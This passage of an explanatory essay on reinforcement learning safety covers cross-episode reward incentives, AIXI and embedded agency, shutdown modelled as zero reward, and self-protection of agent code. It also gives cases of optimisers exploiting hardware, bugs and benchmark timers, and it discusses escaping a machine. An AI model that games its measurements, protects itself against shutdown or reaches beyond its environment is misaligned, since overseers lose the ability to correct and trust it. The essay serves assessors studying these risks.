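- **Shared memory.** *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a power adapter on one of two plates without being told which colour was correct. It received the reward from each episode before the next began, and its success rate rose after the first. This shows that the robot could use information from earlier episodes, but not that it would sacrifice one episode for another. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) gave memory of earlier attempts to agents whose training had rewarded each attempt separately. Their success rate within three attempts rose from 44.1% to 47.9% on the puzzle game Sokoban and fell from 75.2% to 74.0% on a shopping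 task. Agents trained on whole series of attempts reached 55.9% and 89.1%. Memory alone made much less difference than memory combined with an objective that covered several attempts.

- **Outer selection loops.** Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, after which the developers keep the one that does best in the last game. This favours any sacrifice in earlier games that helps in the last. Choosing one agent from 1,000 conveys only about 10 bits of information, though, and Carlsmith notes that such loops may be much weaker than the updates within training. Developers also create an outer loop when they try several versions of a model and release the best. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* puts the general hypothesis this way: patterns of thought that effectively cause themselves to have influence in deployment are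 more likely to have it.

- **Data from earlier policies.** The Go program learns from games played by earlier versions of its network, so a move can affect later versions. The algorithm does not credit the move with their results, however, and each self-play game has one winner and one loser, so the network's average result is always zero. The risk is greater when an algorithm averages rewards over old data, as Q-learning did in the example above, because it can credit an action with rewards that came from earlier behaviour.

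- **Overseers who reward predicted effects.** A developer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over a year can't wait a year before giving each reward. Carlsmith describes an alternative, which is to reward actions that the overseer expects to increase profit in the long term. He does not extend the incentivized episode to cover these predictions, since the profits have not happened yet, but the model may still learn to aim for them. The overseer's predictions may also miss important effects. For example, an overseer might correctly expect a plan to make the company successful in three years without noticing that it would harm other people. *MONA* (2025) uses overseers' judgements in a different way, to remove the agent's incentive to control later rewards.

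Training does not always encourage an agent to use a connection between episodes. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers several copies of a model working on the same codebase, each rewarded separately for its own subtask. A copy that spends time helping another earns less, so training discourages helping even though the copies share the same weights. The essay argues that training similarly discourages a model from leaving clues for later episodes, because doing so uses up actions and a monitor may sometimes penalise it. An assessor who finds a shared file or codebase still has to work out which actions get the credit.

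### A test for cross-episode incentives

Reading the code may not be enough to tell whether training rewards effects beyond one episode, especially when several of these features are present. A developer can test the whole training process by adapting the choice between taking and giving.

1. Add a choice that costs the agent a small amount of reward, c, in the current episode and increases reward in the next by a larger amount, G. The benefit should travel by a route that exists in the real run, such as a shared file.
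2. Create a control version with the same instructions and the same cost, but in which the benefit never arrives.
3. Train agents on both versions, using the full training process, including any outer loops. Repeat this with many random seeds and with different starting policies, including some that already tend to give. If a third of runs would fail, as in the Q-learning experiment, there is about a 13% chance that five runs would all pass.
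4. Train another group with the next episode's reward included in the return. These agents have a clear incentive to give, so they show whether the test can detect one.

If agents give more often when the benefit reaches later episodes than in the control version, training is rewarding an effect beyond the intuitive episode. The developer can then remove the memory, the outer loop and the old data one at a time to find the cause. If agents give equally often in both versions, the benefit to later episodes is not why they give. A language model, for example, might give because it learned from human writing in which generosity is common.

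The result is harder to interpret if agents give little in both versions. If the agents in step 4 also failed to learn to give, the test was too difficult or training was too short. If they did learn to give, the result is evidence against a cross-episode incentive, but only for the route and amounts tested. A larger benefit might still change the agents' behaviour.

Repeating the test with different values of G gives an estimate of how much weight training puts on the next episode's reward. If agents start to prefer giving when G is 20 times c, training is acting roughly as if that reward counted for one-twentieth of its full value.

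## Whether the hardware belongs to the environment

Definitions differ on whether the environment includes the processor that runs the Go program, and in some theories the environment also contains the agent. These views lead to different predictions about how an agent would respond to a shutdown or damage to its machine.

### The textbook's boundary rule

Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. The Go program picks moves, but it cannot set its processor's clock speed or decide which chip runs it. By this rule, the processor is part of the environment, even though the simulator the designers wrote does not include it.

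The three senses of "environment" resolve this. The rule determines what is outside the agent, but it does not require the designers to model all of it. The processor is part of the Go program's physical surroundings but not of its specified or modelled environment. The language-model Go agent, by contrast, plays against a clock, so the speed of its hardware affects the game, though the colour of the server's case does not.

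Sutton and Barto also say that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, and that designers can draw it in different places for different purposes. In a complicated robot, for example, one agent might make high-level decisions that form part of the state for a second agent that controls the motors.

Taken literally, the rule leaves very little inside the agent. The Go network cannot change its own weights at will, because the training algorithm adjusts them. It does not fully control its moves either, since a memory fault could replace the one it selected. This difficulty does not arise in the mathematical model, where the environment always receives the action that the agent selects.

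### An agent outside its world

*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which examines the standard definition of machine intelligence, lists a clear separation between agent and environment as its first strong assumption. AIXI depends on this assumption. Each of its hypotheses has the form

ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ)

where a stands for an action and e for a percept, which is an observation together with a reward. The hypothesis gives the probability of the percepts when the agent takes those actions. It gives no probability to the actions themselves, which arrive from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

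AIXI can still consider a detailed hypothesis about a data centre in which servers overheat and fail. The hypothesis could imply that once a certain server breaks, the screen goes blank and no later action has any effect. But it cannot imply that this server had been choosing AIXI's actions. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will keep choosing the best available action up to its horizon, whatever happens to the machine.

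Computability theory poses another obstacle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate. AIXI therefore does not consider any world containing an exact copy of itself, although it can consider a world containing a computable approximation.

On internet forums, the worry about what such an agent would do to itself is called the anvil problem. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* credits it to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He predicted that AIXI, or a resource-limited version of it, would eventually drop an anvil on itself as an experiment, since neither can represent an outside event changing its own computation. This informal argument gives a reason to doubt that AIXI would protect its hardware, but does not prove that dropping the anvil would ever have the highest expected return.

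As a remedy, Hutter suggests that a human trainer watch AIXI and control its rewards with buttons. The essay *The Problem with AIXI* argues that the trainer would have to lower the reward while AIXI is lifting the anvil, because after the impact it is too late to teach AIXI anything. AIXI could learn to leave anvils alone this way, but it might not learn to avoid a danger that the trainer never thought of, such as flooding.

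*Anvil Problem* also mentions an argument that changing how AIXI treats actions it did not plan may solve the problem in practice. Suppose engineers briefly tamper with the processor so that it outputs action 0 when AIXI's calculation gave action 1. Standard AIXI would treat the 0 as its own choice and learn only what 0 does. The modified version recalculates what it should have chosen, gets 1, and observes the consequences of 0. It can then learn that tampering with the processor stops its choices from having their usual effect. An anvil would presumably make that loss permanent, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. However, the agent still has no hypothesis in which the processor computes its choices, and it must experience some harmless tampering before it can learn to avoid the anvil.

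### Shutdown as a reward of zero

AIXI can represent one kind of death, in which percepts simply stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output. The probabilities that such a program gives to the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death at that step:

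L = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | history, action)

They prove that an agent maximising expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to program this 0, because an agent that receives no more percepts adds no more rewards to its total.

In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged. If the agent can die, however, the constant can change whether it avoids death or seeks it, because a dead agent receives no rewards to which the constant could be added. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 0.3 per step for as long as it survives. Survival is worth 3 and death 0, so the agent avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, survival is worth −7 and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. The designers could prevent this by including death as a state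 and subtracting 1 on every step there too. Death would then be worth −10, and survival would be better by 3, as before.

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

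Smaller changes to the rewards affect how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the agent has a single chance to take a risky action that gives a reward of 1 but kills it with probability p before it receives anything. At γ = 0.9, always taking the safe action is worth 5 and taking the risky one is worth (1 − p) × 5.5, so the agent accepts a risk of death of up to about 9%. Adding 1 to every reward lowers this limit to about 3%, while subtracting 0.4 raises it to 33%.

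Ordinary training algorithms can have the same effect, because they assign no value to anything after a real ending. If the Go program's designers scored a win as 1 and a defeat as −1, and treated a mid-game shutdown as an ending with a reward of 0, a position with a 40% chance of winning would be worth −0.2, so a shutdown would be better than playing on. At a 60% chance of winning, it would be worse. If they instead scored a defeat as 0, the best moves on the board would be the same, but a shutdown would never be better than playing on. The choice of scale makes no difference to the Go program's play, because the program cannot represent or cause a shutdown, but it would matter for an agent that could do both.

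Experience can also mislead an agent about its chance of dying. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same percepts, except that one includes a 1% chance of death at every step. Each time AIXI survives, the safe hypothesis gains weight relative to the risky one. The odds shift towards the safe hypothesis by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Only death could shift the odds back, but the agent can't learn after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death on the path it is following eventually falls to zero, even when the true risk does not. AIXI may still assign a high probability of death to actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

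AIXI's hypotheses still do not represent the hardware as the thing that computes AIXI's actions, and the formalism represents death only as percepts ceasing to arrive.

### Code that the environment can change

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) consider agents that can rewrite their own program, which the environment can read but not change. They test several kinds of agent with the "Simpleton Gambit". AlexMennen (2020) explains in *Simpleton Gambit* that the agent can earn more reward than it could any other way, but only by modifying itself so that it can never again do anything except a default action. A utility-maximising agent accepts if the offer is genuine, but if it has misread the situation, it gives up its ability to act for very little reward.

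Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, lets the environment write to the agent's code as well. They define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reinforcement learning agent could behave in exactly the same way. Suppose the agent can set its own reward signal to 1, and the environment can replace its program only with a "simpleton" that always gets 0. The agent then receives full reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so it maximises reward by protecting its code.

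This argument covers a special case and an agent that already knows how its environment works. But its conclusion depends on whether the agent's code is part of the environment. In a dualistic model, nothing can alter the agent's program, so the same reward gives the agent no reason to protect it.

Protecting the code can also reduce what the agent learns. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent chooses action 0. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never chooses 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

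In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. For example, suppose a Go agent could rewrite its scoring rule so that every game counts as a win. Its future would be perfect under the new rule, but an agent that judged the change by its current rule would leave the rule alone, because the change would probably lead to many lost games.

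### When the environment computes the agent

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment stores the agent's code, but an infinitely fast machine outside the environment runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that machine, so that the environment computes the agent and sets its limits on time and memory. They define the best agent as the starting program π₁, of at most l bits, that maximises V(π₁), where

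V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible next state of the agent, πₜ, and ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into that state. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. Actions and observations do not appear separately, because both are just changes in the bits that the agent and its environment share.

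The formula can rank programs differently from an analysis of the game alone. Suppose program A wins 90% of its games but strains its server, which has a 10% chance of failing permanently after each game. Program B wins 70% of its games with a 1% chance of failure. If u counts wins and the weights fall slowly enough to ignore the decline, A plays 10 games on average and wins 9, while B plays 100 and wins 70, so the formula ranks B higher even though A is better at the game.

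Orseau and Ring conclude that once π₁ is running, everything it does results from the environment's computation. In their view, the only genuine choice is made by whatever selected π₁, such as its programmers, who are also part of the environment. The agent's boundary isn't fixed either, because after the first step π₂ and its successors can cover any part of the environment that the utility function u takes as input, even all of it. The program that scores best under u need not contain any representation of u.

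This generality makes the formula hard to use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework provides no way to compute ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring themselves say that we know very little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. They also say that their model may be a step backward for narrow AI because it hides the interaction loop. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

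Placing the code in the environment also means that no reinforcement learning agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, Orseau and Ring can construct an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to an agent with that code and 1 to every other agent.

An embedded agent's size limits what it can represent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the agent as a small machine that its environment simulates, and shows that the machine's capacity cannot exceed its number of internal states. An agent with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ internal states. A world that contains those bits and one other independent bit has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so the agent cannot have a separate internal state for each state of the world.

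An agent that reasons about itself faces further difficulties. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can prove something about its results. If the proof system is too strong, it can become inconsistent and lead the agent to approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent may reject obviously good ones. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by ranking programs from outside, which leaves open how a program inside the world should reason.

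Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) brings these difficulties together. An embedded agent has no fixed input or output channels, is smaller than the world it has to model, may need to reason about itself, and is made of parts that the rest of the world can change. A dualistic agent can evaluate an action by feeding it into a model of the environment. An embedded agent's full model also contains the program that selects the action, so if that program will choose action 1, it is unclear what the model should predict for action 0.

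### Predicting actions as well as percepts

Wyeth and Hutter try the most direct way to embed AIXI. In their variant, joint AIXI, each hypothesis generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so a single set of rules can explain both. The agent's own action is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to running on a healthy server, where it would pick action 1 with probability 0.9, and on a faulty one, where it would pick action 1 with probability 0.1. If it picks action 1, the weight on the healthy server rises to 90%. In standard AIXI, picking an action does not by itself change the weights of the hypotheses.

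Joint AIXI's model can fail to learn a very simple environment in which the reward equals the action, either 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability the model assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. Under AIXI's own model, that probability stays above a fixed positive number. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no computer program could generate the sequence. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so the result does not show that it would behave badly in practice.

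Their positive result depends on removing the shortfall in probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. If the probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, the model eventually learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment that the theory allows, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question. Without the shortfall, however, the model has no built-in way to represent the end of its percepts.

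In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also study agents that predict their own actions, but each hypothesis their agents consider is a "universe" containing both the agent and everything around it. They use reflective oracles, theoretical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when the future does not resemble the past.

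Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets a reward of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting adds 1 to an agent's reward whatever the other copy does, so a dualistic agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect. If an agent instead treats its choice as evidence and expects its copy to match it with probability q, its expected reward is 2q from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 3/4.

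Meulemans and colleagues prove that, when their hypotheses include the truth, these agents come close to a state in which each one's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The theory still assumes unlimited computation. Cooperation would also gain nothing in Go, where one player's win is the other's loss. For hardware, the important change is that a joint hypothesis can predict that once a server breaks, the agent's actions will no longer follow its plan. An agent that plans with this prediction, instead of assuming its later actions will be optimal, has a reason to keep the server working.

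### What a choice of boundary cannot change

If designers can choose between a dualistic and an embedded model, the boundary may seem to be a matter of convention. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which he introduced in 2020, make this idea precise. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possibilities for the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each combination. The same set of worlds can have many frames. Here is one for a single turn in Go:

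| Agent's option | Power stays on | Power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Play at A | Stone at A | No stone |
| Play at B | Stone at B | No stone |

In this frame, the agent cannot ensure that a stone appears, because the power may fail. If we move the power supply to the agent's side, so that "agent" means the program together with a powered machine, its options are now a stone at A, a stone at B or no stone, and it can ensure any of them. Redrawing the boundary changes what "the agent" controls but changes nothing in the data centre, where no stone appears in either frame when the power is off.

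Abel and colleagues make the broader claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether a system counts as an agent, and to what degree, depends on a frame of reference. Part of their argument is that there is no frame-independent way to decide where a system ends or whether an action originated inside it. On this view, the question of whether the processor is part of the agent has no answer until someone specifies a frame.

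The causal facts are the same whether or not the hardware counts as part of the environment. Cutting the power stops the program either way. An assessor can test this, as well as whether the program's moves affect the power supply, without deciding what counts as the agent. But where the boundary is drawn does affect which of these facts an analysis includes. An analysis that leaves out power failures cannot show that the agent benefits from preventing them, even if the agent does.

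### Which boundary fits the Go program

An assessor checking whether the training code rewards the right thing can use the specified environment and leave the processor out, because including it would not change how the code computes the reward. To find out whether the network can plan around its processor, the assessor needs the modelled environment. Neither the network's input grids nor its search represents a processor.

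"Environment" should mean the physical surroundings when deciding how to isolate the machine, who may change it and what a hardware fault could do. This analysis has to include the processor, even if the program has no goals concerning it. For example, the operators of a chess computer need to know that it can overheat, whether or not its program has a goal of staying cool.

An embedded model is useful when an agent can affect the machinery that computes its later choices. The language-model Go agent, for example, can run shell commands. If one of those commands could stop the agent's own process, a model that assumes the agent will always go on acting would predict wrongly. For the Go network, which can only choose moves, a dualistic model is usually accurate enough, as long as the assessor separately checks whether those moves could affect the machine running the network.

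What an agent learns about shutdowns also depends on how the training code handles unfinished games. If the code scores them as 0, a shutdown is worth more than a likely defeat. If it scores them as defeats, a shutdown is never better than playing on. If it discards them, the network learns nothing about shutdowns from this training, because only completed games are used to update it. The agent could still have learned about shutdowns from another source, as a language model might from its pretraining data.

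## Whether actions in a game can reach the machine that runs it

A move by the Go program is a choice among 362 options, but a physical chip computes it, and the same machine computes later moves. Training can reinforce a move's effect on the machine only under two conditions. The move must affect the machine in some way that the rules of Go don't cover, and that effect must then change something the optimiser scores. (The optimiser is whatever process selects among behaviours, such as reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm.) If the effect doesn't change anything the optimiser scores, the agent might still disturb the machine by accident, but training would have no tendency to make the disturbance more common.

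### Following a channel back to the score

Here are four things that could happen outside the board while the Go program plays:

| Effect | Does the choice of move change it? | Can it change who wins? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip heats up | Hardly, if every move takes the same amount of calculation | Only if the search has a time limit |
| The game uses electricity and storage | Yes, because some moves lead to longer games | Only if the code stops long games early |
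| A technician upgrades the machine after poor play | Yes | Not on average in self-play, because both sides get the upgrade |
| The opponent's program fails | Only if some legal move triggers a fault in it | Yes, if a failure counts as a forfeit |

In the first row, whether a hot chip affects the score depends on how the code limits the search. If the search runs a fixed number of simulations per move, a chip slowed by heat takes longer to pick the same move. If the search runs for a fixed number of seconds, the slower chip completes fewer simulations and may pick a worse move.

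Even when a channel is complete, the optimiser can select behaviours for how they use it only if they use it differently. If every possible move heats the chip by the same amount, the heat gives no move an advantage. Once the operators freeze the network's weights and use the network only for matches, a channel can still cause an accident, but the program will not learn from the result.

An assessor can test the return link, from the machine to the game, by changing the machine and leaving the game alone. For example, they could replay the same games with the same random numbers on a cooler chip or with half the memory. If every move and result stays the same, chip temperature and memory size do not affect the score within the range tested. The outward link, from the game to the machine, needs a separate test in which the assessor changes the moves and measures the machine.

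### Circuits that used more than their wiring

The clearest case of an optimiser using physics that nobody had specified comes from electronics. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be given different functions and connections. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells but no clock and no outside components. Each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the tones were about 100,000 times longer.

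A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The algorithm started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and played it five bursts of each tone in random order. The score was essentially the difference between the circuit's average output voltage for the two tones. The algorithm kept the best string unchanged and produced the rest of the next generation by recombining and mutating the better strings. Thompson reset the chip before every test so that no circuit could benefit from what the last one left behind. At about five seconds per test, the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

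The final circuit appeared to work perfectly. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson held as many constant as he could without changing its performance, which left 32 that mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

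Nothing in this process represented electromagnetism. The algorithm received one score per circuit and no information about what produced it. If a mutation changed how two cells interacted and this improved the score, the mutated string left more descendants. Gradient-based training has the same property. REINFORCE, for example, makes an action more likely if it earns more reward, whatever the reason. Training can therefore teach an agent to use its hardware even if the agent can't represent that hardware.

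Thompson reports that his circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range it had been exposed to during evolution. Outside that range, the output flickered for a small fraction of the time on one of the two tones. The circuit is sometimes described as more fragile than this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, states that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. He proposed testing each future circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly on the others.

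*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a circuit that used something outside the device. Layzell was trying to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches. A random circuit was extremely unlikely to oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, to give evolution a starting point.

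Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and unsteady. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Tracks on the circuit board served as an antenna, and the signals were stable enough over the 2-millisecond measurement to pass for oscillation. The reward for strong output, which had helped make the intended task learnable, also rewarded circuits for amplifying these signals.

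Other circuits in the same laboratory depended on equipment around them. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because current had been flowing to ground through it. One stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These accidents are good evidence of a channel because each removed a single link and changed the circuit's behaviour.

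Bird and Layzell argue that this is practically impossible to reproduce in simulation, because the experimenter decides in advance which influences exist. A simulated transistor can't pick up a radio signal unless someone writes code for radio signals. This is a reason to think the Go program is isolated, since nothing in the state of a simulated board responds to heat, current or radio waves. But the simulator is also a program running on a computer, and its code may do things its programmers never intended.

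### Mistakes in the program that runs the game

In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. According to Lehman and colleagues, one entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Its output encoding let it play on squares extremely far from the rest of the game. Evolution favoured networks that made such a move immediately, because it won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

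To illustrate the memory problem with invented numbers, suppose a player places a stone a million squares away in both directions. The rules allow this move and don't mention memory. A program that stores every square of a rectangular board would then need to store about 10¹² squares, which takes a terabyte at one byte each.

In this case, the outward link existed because a legal move could make another program request unlimited storage. The return link existed because the organisers counted a crash as a loss for the program that crashed. If they had replayed those games, the distant moves would have brought no advantage. The Go program has neither link in self-play, since its board always has 361 points and its opponent is a copy of itself. In a match against someone else's program, an unusual but legal position might trigger a fault in that program.

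Sometimes an action reaches the scoring system without giving the program that took it an advantage over others. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved repairs to faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with target files on the computer. One candidate accidentally deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score, which made the results meaningless. Because all the scores were the same, selection could not favour the candidate that had deleted the files.

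The game *Q\*bert* shows how an optimiser can find a bug without reaching beyond the game program. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks on Atari games with an evolution strategy, which works as follows:

1. Make 798 copies of a network with 1.7 million parameters, and add different random noise to each.
2. Let each copy play one episode and record its score.
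3. Take the 50 best copies and move the original network towards a weighted average of them.
4. Repeat with the new network.

The weights depend only on rank. With 50 copies selected, the best receives about 8% of the total weight, whether it beat the next one by ten points or by a million. A lucky discovery therefore has limited influence on any single update to the network, and it spreads only if later noisy copies keep repeating it.

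In one run on *Q\*bert*, the network learned to finish the first level and then jump between platforms, seemingly at random. The game failed to advance to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best at around 24,000. The trick was unreliable. With the same weights but different starting conditions, 22 of 30 evaluation games ended with a low score, so the average was about 263,000.

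A second strategy was to jump off the platforms so that an enemy would follow and die. Lehman and colleagues attribute this strategy to a known bug that prevents the game from counting the agent's death, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent loses a life and earns enough points from the enemy to gain another. If so, the strategy exploits the scoring system and needs no bug.

Whether the million-point bug lies inside the specified environment depends on what the designers are taken to have specified. The bug violates the apparent rules of *Q\*bert*, but the agent's environment was the program, and the program awarded the points. Neither account suggests that the agent affected other software or the computer. The five-in-a-row player did affect other software, because its moves used up memory, which the rules did not mention. Classifying both cases only as "exploiting bugs" would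 miss this difference.

### Games scored on hardware by design

Some designers deliberately make the reward depend on the hardware. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for these algorithms into a single-player game for an agent called AlphaTensor. The position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication of two matrices. Each move subtracts a simpler array, and the agent tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible, because each move corresponds to one multiplication in the finished algorithm. According to Google DeepMind (2022), the agent started without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms.

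In this basic version, as in Go, the computer's speed doesn't affect the reward. But the researchers also trained AlphaTensor with an extra reward for algorithms that ran quickly on a particular chip. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, a summary of the work, reports that the algorithms for an Nvidia V100 graphics processor were a median of 8.5% faster than the usual implementation, and those for Google's TPUs, which are specialised machine-learning chips, were 10.3% faster. With this extra reward, the same moves can earn different rewards on different chips, so the chip's behaviour is part of the specified environment.

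The relevant chip is the one that runs the timing test, which doesn't have to be the one that runs the agent. If an agent is rewarded for code that runs fast on a V100, its objective depends on what happens on that V100. This gives it no reason to prefer a faster processor for its own calculations unless those calculations also affect the reward.

A more recent system, AlphaEvolve, works on program code directly. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code for computing on encrypted data. Language models propose changes to the code, the system compiles and scores each version, and the best correct versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve has also been applied to AlphaTensor's original problem. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known results for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved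 on them for 14.

Measuring real running time creates a new problem, because the reward depends on what the timer records. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) trains models to write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and gives up to three rewards for each attempt. A kernel earns 0.4 if it compiles and another 1.0 if its output is correct. If it also runs s times as fast as the baseline, with s at least 1, it earns

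min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5)

Doubling the speed therefore gives a reward of 0.375, and quadrupling it gives the maximum of 1.5. Without the cap, a faulty measurement showing a hundredfold speed-up would give about 16.6. With the cap, it gives no more than a real fourfold speed-up, though a false fourfold reading would still give the full 1.5.

This concern arises in practice. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernel-writing agents, reports that some agents produced code with artificially low running times by exploiting how the benchmark timed it. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) warns that models can come to exploit measurement flaws during training, and includes a check for this in its own training process. In both cases, the designers deliberately ran the agent's code on hardware and used the measured result to compute the score. The agents found ways to change the score by exploiting the measurement,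 without making the improvement it was supposed to record.

### Whether a Go program would crash first

According to one argument, the Go program's moves might affect the machine that runs it, but this is no cause for alarm. The reasoning is that, with enough training, AlphaZero might eventually find a sequence of moves that crashed the software. It would cause many such crashes before it found a sequence that let it break out and acquire more computing power, and either outcome may take too much training to matter.

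A rough calculation supports the part about elaborate sequences. At 200 moves per game, AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go contained about 4.2 billion moves. If every move were a random choice among the 362 outputs, a particular sequence of three consecutive moves would turn up about 90 times, a particular sequence of four about once in every four such training runs, and a particular sequence of five about once in 1,500. Real play is far from random, and a stronger network concentrates on good moves, so further training does not keep adding unusual sequences at the same rate.

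Optimisers need less luck to find complicated solutions when partial solutions earn partial credit. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the scoring recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold. He succeeded after switching to average voltage, which gave credit for small improvements. Layzell had to reward strong output for the same reason. In Go, the first half of a sequence of moves that would take control of the computer earns nothing, and probably weakens the program's position.

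Even if moves in a game could gain the system more computing power, self-play would not reward them for doing so. A faster processor would help both White and Black, and the algorithm would not credit any later improvement to the moves that caused the upgrade.

The prediction that crashes come first is less certain than the prediction that elaborate escapes are unlikely. Training favours the easiest way to raise the score, which may not be a crash. The *Q\*bert* network, for example, found a bug that added points while the game kept running. If the code discards crashed games, training does not reward crashing, and crashes may happen only by chance. If the code has no fault that a legal game can trigger, play cannot crash it.

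A crash that affects the whole training system stops the run and draws the engineers' attention, but a crash that affects only the opponent's program can win the game, as it did in the five-in-a-row tournament. Before relying on the argument, an assessor should therefore check how the code scores an interrupted game and whether one player's move can interrupt only the other player's program.

The main limits on the danger from the Go network are its narrow output and the lack of any partial reward for reaching beyond the game. The length of training matters much less. The argument is little reassurance about an agent with a wider range of actions, particularly one that already has information about computers and so does not need to discover a long sequence of actions by chance.

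### When the agent can operate the computer

The language-model agent that plays Go through a computer can run shell commands, so one action can directly start a program, fill a disk or slow other calculations. Whether these effects on the machine can in turn affect the game depends on how the designers set it up. For instance, if the agent's commands share a processor with the program that checks its moves, a heavy calculation might delay the checker. That delay affects the score only if it can change who wins or forfeits.

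Language models also learn about files, processes and game engines from their training text. A language model might work out on its first attempt that a game is stored in a file and use that fact in its plan, whereas Thompson's circuit came to depend on its chip only after thousands of generations of selection.

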